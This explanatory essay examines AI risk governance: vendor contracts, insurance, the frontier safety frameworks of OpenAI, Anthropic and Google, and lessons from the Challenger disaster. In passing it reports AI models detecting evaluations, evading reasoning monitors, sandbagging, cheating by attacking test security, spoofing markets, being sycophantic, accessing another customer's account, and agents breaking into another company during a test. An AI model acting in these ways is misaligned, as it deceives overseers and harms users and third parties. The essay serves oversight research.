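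Widder and Nafus found most of their interviewees through public email addresses, existing contacts and paid services, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. But they give examples of how hard it can be for information to get back from users to developers. One company let people get its software either through an anonymous download or by registering an email address. An employee preferred registration because the company could then contact its users. Another interviewee knew all his current clients, but doubted that he could keep track of 10,000.

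*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a company at the end of the supply chain may not know which risks it has taken on. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realize they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when a customer uses several suppliers' components together. The paper proposes that the user keep primary responsibility and that suppliers take a share that reflects their knowledge and control. That seems fair, and it would give suppliers a reason to ask customers what they are seeing.

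### Hospitals that buy their models

Customers can make up for some of what a supplier leaves out by testing the model themselves. Banks have the same difficulty with vendor models under SR 26-2, but the evidence on hospitals is better. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that about 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79 percent got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 61 percent had checked their models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and only 44 percent had used such data to check for bias.

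Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to do these checks, so a poor hospital may face the same uncertainty about a model as a rich one but have nobody to investigate it. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, and a "yes" could mean anything from a thorough study to a few hours' work in a spreadsheet.

Local testing can reveal serious faults in a model. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of it on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train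 it on their own patients' data before using it.

Leaving some of the doubt with users worked about as well as it can in the Michigan study. The researchers had patient records showing who developed sepsis and the expertise to compare them with the alerts. They also published the result, so Epic and its other customers could learn from it. But most hospitals that notice too many false alarms will just turn the alerts off.

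### What a contract hands over

A contract determines who pays if the remaining doubts about a model prove justified. In a *warranty*, the seller makes a promise about the product. In an *indemnity*, one side promises to cover the other's costs if an outsider makes a certain kind of claim. Contracts also restrict what the customer may do with a model, and usually cap what either side can owe the other.

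OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 are a fairly typical example. OpenAI promised that its service would match its documentation, but not that the output would be accurate. It agreed to cover customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. Customers agreed to cover OpenAI against claims about the applications they built with it. With some exceptions, neither side could owe more than the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

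A lender might pay $5,000 a month for a language model to sort loan applications. If the model wrongly rejects several hundred people, putting this right could cost the lender $1.5 million. Even if the lender proves that OpenAI broke the contract, a cap like this one limits its claim to $60,000, or 4 percent of the loss.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for capping its liability. It sells the same model to people who write menus or sort loans, often without knowing how they use it, and could not keep the price at $5,000 a month if it had to insure every possible use. The lender chose to use the model for loans and can add human checks. But only OpenAI can retrain the underlying model, and under the cap it would bear little of the loss if it didn't.

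The lender can test the model's answers, but the terms also barred customers from trying to discover the service's underlying components. OpenAI promised not to use business customers' data to improve its services. Customers have good reasons to want that promise, but it makes OpenAI rely more on them to warn it of problems. A lender that finds a strange pattern in its rejections may ask its lawyers before telling anyone, and they may well advise it to keep quiet.

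### What insurers exclude and what they cover

A company that can't recover its losses from a supplier may try its insurer. Many ordinary liability policies had no wording on AI, so it was unclear whether they covered its mistakes. Insurers have started explicitly excluding those mistakes. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some kinds of policy, which would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

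Insurers have particular reason to worry about a model that many of their customers share. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $10 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the companies use one model that fails for all of them or for none, the average cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion. Rating agencies had the same problem with correlated losses on mortgages, and insurers have even less history from which to estimate the correlation.

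When an insurer excludes AI-related losses, the uncertainty returns to the company that bought the policy, perhaps without its managers noticing. Managers who read the exclusion get no new evidence about the AI, but they may at least ask what the company is using it for.

Specialist AI insurance is more promising. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover for AI failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs well below what Armilla expected. Such an insurer gets evidence that most customers never see. It can refuse cover or charge more until the maker fixes a fault, and compare claims from many companies.

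A policy of this kind works best for failures that show up as a drop in performance, whereas the spoofing model's profits would have gone up. Insurers also learn mostly from claims, and people claim only when they have lost something. In run 212, the refund model tried to open another customer's account but then issued the correct refund, so there would have been nothing to claim for.

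## How AI laboratories divide responsibility for a model's safety

The laboratory that trained the language model behind the refund system could investigate run 212 better than any customer or insurer, because it has the weights and the training records. It also decides whether to release the next version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published rules for such decisions when a model might be capable of causing a disaster. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

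The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023.

### From test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. If the model looks dangerous, they also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that can ask for more research or recommend for or against release. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The board can reverse the decision, and OpenAI (2025) told an AI summit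 in Paris that the board's safety committee can also delay a release.

The advisory group has less power than the bank's risk committee, whose approval the loan model needed. The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI writes that the group can't "filibuster". The members may have plenty of expertise, but they have little of the independence and standing that bank regulators look for in effective challenge. However, OpenAI documents their reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of it, so a chief executive who overrules them may have to explain why to the staff.

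Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. In-house experts draft the report and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether it is adequate and what to do about the models. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally receive the report after that decision, but they must approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

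Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, staff assess the remaining risk. For the most dangerous models, they add a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. "The appropriate governance function" then decides whether the risk is acceptable, but Google doesn't say whether that is a committee or one executive.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
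|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the findings | Staff, in two reports | In-house experts, in a Risk Report | Unnamed staff |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and usually some outsiders | Internal and outside experts "as needed" |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule or must agree | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the trust must agree in some cases | Unclear |
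| What the board sees | Its safety committee can demand reports | The report, the decision and the internal criticism | Unclear for a single release |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue and also has the final say, or an equal share of it, on whether the risk is acceptable. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, was in a similar position when he relied on his risk staff in raising the bank's risk limit. A chief executive can weigh safety against the company's other needs, but only if the advisers' doubts reach them intact.

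### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger protections. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. A model reaches the High threshold for hacking if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

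OpenAI has to turn graded test results into a yes-or-no decision about whether a model has reached a threshold. For each automated test, it picks a score in advance that suggests the model may have done so. Suppose that score is 50 percent on 40 hacking tasks. A model that would solve 55 percent of such tasks in the long run will, by chance, solve fewer than 20 of these 40 about one time in five. For reasons like this, the advisory group also uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". A model just under the threshold may need no new safeguards, while one just over it needs the full set.

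Setting a limit in advance helps because managers agree more easily to a burdensome rule when no particular product is at stake, and find it harder to argue their way out of it later. Google adds a margin by setting an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level. But if a model sets off the alert and Google judges that the dangerous level is still distant, it may respond by changing the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it is also roughly what JPMorgan did when its traders exceeded their limit.

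Once a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. Basel's backtest has faults, but it specifies a 99 percent confidence level. OpenAI has no long record of disasters to calculate such a figure from, but it could still state in advance what evidence would stop it from releasing a model.

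Thresholds also measure a model's abilities rather than its behavior, so they can miss misalignment. OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update nine days after it published the current framework. Flattery isn't one of the three dangerous abilities, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the framework gave nobody a reason to stop the update. The framework does require protection against a misaligned model in some cases, such as large-scale internal use of a model rated High in hacking, but only after the model has been judged capable enough to need it.

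### The Astra pause of August 2026

OpenAI's Critical threshold first affected a real model in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 7, said the company "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and experts' assessments.

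Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. In practice, it tightened its security rules and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new rules but that a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

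The threshold clearly explains the restrictions on Astra, but the wider two-week pause might have happened without it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it took the two-week pause after the incident to harden its training systems.

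By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a file.

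In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on August 28. Twenty-five days had passed since it first wrote that it could not rule out Critical ability.

The threshold helped in that OpenAI acted on a possibility without waiting for proof. A company under pressure to launch could easily have spent those weeks arguing about whether the tests were conclusive. But OpenAI had not updated the framework before a model reached Critical, as it had written in 2025 that it expected to do. It therefore had to decide what counted as adequate protection while a finished or nearly finished model was waiting. That is a bad time to write a standard because the pressure to launch can influence the decision, which is also why it is a good idea to set a threshold early. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)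 reports that a revision was under way in August, but a new version does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### Sixteen opinions and a risk report

Astra's test results were fairly clear. Anthropic had a harder case in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. According to the model's system card, a public document about its testing and behavior, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

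The rule of three doesn't apply to the survey's count of zero in 16, because 16 colleagues giving their opinion of one model are closer to a single test than to 16 independent ones. They had used the model for real work, so they may have known about weaknesses that the tests missed. But they also worked for the company that wanted to release it, and few people like to write that a machine could do a junior colleague's job. A firm that has to rely on such a survey could ask for probabilities and reasons instead of a yes or no, keep the answers anonymous, and check after three months which predictions came true.

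Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a Sabotage Risk Report explaining why it thought the model was unlikely to undermine the company's work from within. Readers can disagree with a particular step in such a report, which they can't do if they are told only that the model is "below the threshold".

An earlier report of this kind, a 2025 pilot on Claude Opus 4, better shows how to record dissent. Anthropic had an internal stress-testing team and METR review the report, and published both reviews. Both groups accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

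Later that February, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy around Risk Reports. Under the current version, internal criticism goes with the report to the chief executive, then to the board and the trust, so the directors can read an objection even if the drafters rejected it. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final report. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the criticism.

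The rewrite also made the policy less binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

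Anthropic has also set a higher threshold for automated research. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, progress has doubled in speed when one year brings the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which would normally take two years. Deciding how much of the increase came from automation will again take judgment.

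### When the model knows it is a test

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model it had held back in August. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Many tests look artificial enough for a capable model to notice, so a model that recognizes a test isn't necessarily misaligned. But a threshold based on test results only works if the model behaves similarly outside tests.

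Suppose a model would bypass a security restriction in 10 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 2 percent of them. If the next version recognizes 95 percent, the measured rate falls to 0.5 percent. The company would report a fourfold improvement, although the model behaves as badly as before in real use.

OpenAI's safety case for the original Astra included a test of this sort. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. The most obvious explanation, which may be correct, is that OpenAI's alignment training worked. The later finding about GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that the original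 Astra recognized these traps. But a model that recognized them could also have scored zero, so the result is weaker evidence that the training worked than the drop from 56 percent suggests.

A model could also hide its abilities, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. If it deliberately failed some hacking tasks, it could score below a threshold its abilities had passed, and OpenAI would apply fewer safeguards to it. OpenAI plans to address this by finding ways to draw out the model's full ability, or by using a cautious upper estimate of what it can do. The second method requires guessing how much ability the model is hiding, which can't be determined from the test scores.

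Google has a threshold for models that are so aware of their situation, and so good at getting around basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out" that they could seriously undermine human control. Once a model reaches this threshold, Google periodically reviews the risk, including the risk from use inside the company. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt that tests can't remove, though Google's staff still need tests to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

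### Separate safety teams and embedded staff

When tests and thresholds leave much to judgment, it matters who judges and whom they work for. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. The company's stated reason was "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

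OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. A spokesperson told the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), gives both accounts.

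The two accounts mostly describe the same arrangement, but they differ over whether several specialists who share a boss still make up a team. This difference has practical consequences. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each see only half of that danger, so someone needs the time to combine what they find. On OpenAI's account, that would presumably be Jain or someone close to her.

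A separate team also makes it clear who to ask about a decision afterwards. As TNW points out, regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could hold a named team to its decision. The team's members also have less to lose by delaying a launch. A safety researcher whose manager is judged on shipping the product is in much the same position as the HBOS risk directors who expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank.

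The main argument for putting safety staff inside research and product teams is that they learn more there. They hear about a strange training run in conversation, whereas a separate team may read about it weeks later in a report that others have shortened. TNW adds that a company can send warnings to a central team and then not act on them. The testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off" were close to the model, and they would not have found this in a central document.

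A lab should be able to get most of both benefits by having safety staff sit with the engineers while the head of safety decides their pay and promotion. OpenAI's description of its arrangement is compatible with this. The lab would still need someone with the authority to stop work. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra about a week after the reported reorganization, so someone there still had enough authority to slow it, but TNW notes that the company hasn't said who made the decision.

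### Schuett's three lines

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2023) proposes that AI companies adopt the arrangement banks use. Researchers and product developers would be the first line of defense, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett expects this to expose risks that nobody covers, improve how companies manage the rest, and let directors oversee executives without relying solely on them for information.

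At OpenAI, the first two lines would roughly be the people training Astra and the people assessing its hacking ability. The laboratories' frameworks include much less that could serve as a third line. The closest equivalent is probably the outside review Anthropic commissions about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

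The British Parliament complained that the three lines of defense gave banks a false sense of security, and the same complaint applies to AI companies. In a follow-up paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett accepts that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognize bad practice. This last condition is harder for AI companies to meet than for banks, because nobody has audited tests for sandbagging for twenty years, as some bank auditors have audited lending. An auditor could also have confirmed that OpenAI ran every test on its list in April 2025 and still not noticed that the list had no test for sycophancy.

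Auditors can answer some useful questions without knowing much about AI, such as whether monitoring covers everything it should. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. An auditor could have found that gap in an afternoon by comparing a list of training runs with a list of monitored runs. The board would then have known about the gap, though perhaps no one would have acted on it.

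### Who outside the company can demand the evidence

A bank examiner can ask for the validation report on a loan model and question the validator, even under the looser guidance of 2026. Because an examiner might do this, a bank's validators have some standing that the staff of an AI laboratory lack.

Outsiders who examine a laboratory's models mostly do so on the laboratory's terms. OpenAI works with outside testers when it decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. Anthropic has committed to an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. These powers make the trust the closest thing to an examiner in any of the three frameworks,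 although it is part of Anthropic's own governance.

Governments have begun to turn the voluntary policies into law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, so state officials learn mainly what a company has written up or what has already gone wrong. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, since it can request documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

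The AI Office could therefore obtain a Capabilities Report or the transcripts behind it. But an official making a written request has to know roughly what to ask for, and early signs of misalignment are often in files that nobody outside the team has heard of. Large banks have year-round examiners, who can find out what exists by talking to people.

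## How warning signs get lost between teams

A company's directors can know as little about a team's files as an outside official does. Safety researchers have several explanations for why warning signs inside an organization don't get passed on or come to seem less serious. They developed most of these explanations by studying physical disasters, so some fit opaque models better than others.

### Turner's incubation period

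*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. The disasters had several causes in common. Institutions held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous, they neglected complaints from outsiders, and what Turner called *decoy* problems drew attention away from the real danger.

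In the 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, Turner coined the term *disaster incubation* for the slow build-up to a disaster. The blog post *Disaster Incubation* explains that people misread what they see (the cognitive factor) and the organization scatters the information among them (the sociological factor).

In the example of the trading model that learned to spoof the market, the engineer's possible bug and the security officer's possible intruder drew attention away from the real cause. If the cancellations jumped three times in a month, the engineer's log might contain one restart, the security log one password change and the trader's notes nothing, so nobody would know that there had been three jumps.

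Decoys are a bigger problem with opaque models because misalignment and ordinary bugs can produce the same symptoms. But scattered information is easier to piece together. A firm that stores its model's transcripts can search a year of them for one kind of behavior in an afternoon, though someone first has to think of what to search for.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA's engineers had connected the warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. They studied the problem for years and repeatedly concluded that it was safe to fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal.

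The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the hot gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. By that standard, any burn mark on a ring was a failure of the design.

| Date | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
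|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | They did not report it to the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal if the main one failed | NASA stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived its rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Two main rings had eroded | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of damage had sealed in a test |
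| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past main rings and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A main ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA's booster manager imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |
| January 1986 | Engineers were still working on a fix | Staff recorded the problem as closed, five days before the launch |

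The standard had moved from no damage to damage that a ring had survived in a laboratory. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why each step seemed reasonable. Some signals were *mixed*, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Others were *weak*, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became *routine*, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

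One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians blew air into the joints to test for leaks, and this could leave holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. The engineers knew about this side effect but accepted it because a ring that didn't seal could pass a weaker test.

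Vaughan's second mechanism is *structural secrecy*, the way an organization's division of labor keeps people from knowing what others know. Each launch went through four levels of review. The upper levels depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, so they received the conclusion that the joint was safe and based their own reviews on it. March and Simon would have called this uncertainty absorption. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and its outside safety panel visited infrequently.

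The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident and Vaughan disagree about what senior officials knew, but their accounts are mostly compatible. The Commission found that officials at the two most senior levels had never heard of the launch constraint or the six waivers, and that the decision to launch rested on incomplete information. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, and that the organization's structure hid only how serious it was. Officials discussed and accepted the erosion at the top-level review in March 1984, so they knew about the problem but understood it as a minor one that their engineers had under control.

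NASA replaced managers and changed its procedures, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck the wing. Foam had come off the same spot on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003). A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it."

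Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's ideas to AI companies. They point out that engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but often can't tell whether an AI model's odd behavior is an anomaly, which makes deviance easier to normalize. NASA could have noticed that its erosion limit had risen from zero to 0.090 inches, but a company that never wrote down how often its model may ignore an instruction has no limit to compare with.

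Structural secrecy may be somewhat weaker at an AI company, because a director with no technical training would learn little from a burnt O-ring but can understand a transcript in which a model lies to a customer, provided the director knows the transcript exists.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and one engineer, Robert Ebeling, later said they were "way below our data base". The engineers had reason to think cold rubber would be too stiff to seal. In a laboratory test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

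On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. But they could not say at what temperature a joint would fail, because no shuttle had launched in colder conditions. The flight record also seemed to contradict them, since O-rings had suffered damage at 75°F as well as at 53°F. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation over the engineers' objections.

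The people on the call had compared only the flights with damage. The Commission added the flights without any and found that rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about one in 300. This somewhat overstates the case, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure in these joints. But even among the 15 flights since that change, six of them damaged, the chance is only about one in 90. The engineers had better evidence than they realized, and only a few hours to prepare their charts.

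Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes the disaster to the engineers not having enough data to persuade NASA's managers. That is true, but only because the engineers had to do the persuading. Barkett and colleagues argue that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so people urging caution had to show that a launch was unsafe. If NASA had required proof that the joint would work at 26°F, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

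The objection also stayed at a low level. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at the NASA center in charge of the boosters, suggested alerting the shuttle program's manager, but Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

An AI company's staff could be in a worse position than Thiokol's engineers, who had a physical explanation for why cold mattered. A tester who has seen an opaque model misbehave four times may have no theory of the cause. But the tester can often do the missing experiment that evening, by running the model a thousand times under the suspicious conditions. (If the model recognizes the test, a clean result will prove little.)

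### Drift toward the boundary

NASA's managers discussed the damage and chose to accept it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that an organization can become dangerous without anyone making such a choice. He described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and a possible accident. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work and keep those that save effort, while managers encourage those that save money. Both pressures push the work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

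Extra safeguards can hide a gradual loss of safety. Suppose a company has three independent checks that each miss 10 percent of dangerous faults. If ten such faults arise each year, one gets past all three checks about once a century. If a busy team stops doing its check, one gets past the other two about once a decade. The team will probably see no difference for years and conclude that the check was a waste of time. Rasmussen argues that layered defenses are therefore likely to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates.

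One team's safety can also depend on shortcuts that other teams have taken. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to be efficient, and none could see how all the decisions fit together.

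Retraining a model can make unchanged working practices unsafe. Reading one transcript in a thousand might be enough for a model that only answers questions, but too little for a successor that can send payments. Automated tests take little effort to repeat, though, so staff have less reason to skip them than a ferry crew has to skip an inspection. They save less effort if someone has to read the results.

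Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practice working near it. He thinks safety campaigns also help, but only while they continue. AI companies use capability thresholds to try to mark a boundary in advance, but with an opaque model nobody knows exactly where it is.

### Lucky escapes

A *near miss* is an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards, when they should treat them as warnings that came without the harm of a failure. Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate a fictional manager of a space mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when the mission had gone well, and much lower when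 it had failed.

They also tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants in one experiment controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely, with a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also read that the rover had come through earlier storms. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in Harvard Business Review in 2011 that about three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the other participants.

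The earlier escapes do little to justify this, because they would be weak evidence that storms were less dangerous than the forecast implied. A rover with a 40 percent chance of failing in each storm would survive three storms 22 percent of the time. Both groups also still put the risk at 40 percent, and those who knew of the escapes were just more comfortable with it.

Losing a simulated rover harms nobody, so the effect could be smaller in real decisions. But Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, in field data from the 1970s on people who let their insurance lapse after escaping flood damage by luck.

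Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate as high as one in eight missions.

The wording of a near-miss report may change how people react to it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

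In run 212, the refund model tried to open another customer's account, a near miss that the tester's script scored as a pass. Unlike NASA, a company can measure how lucky it was after a near miss like this by repeating the same request 500 times and counting how often the model gets into the account.

### Why people keep quiet

By December 1985 Ebeling believed that Thiokol should ship no more rocket motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the other members of the team working on the problem. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

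This kind of silence is common. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. They mainly feared getting a bad name or damaging a relationship, or thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample is small, but the reasons are plausible.

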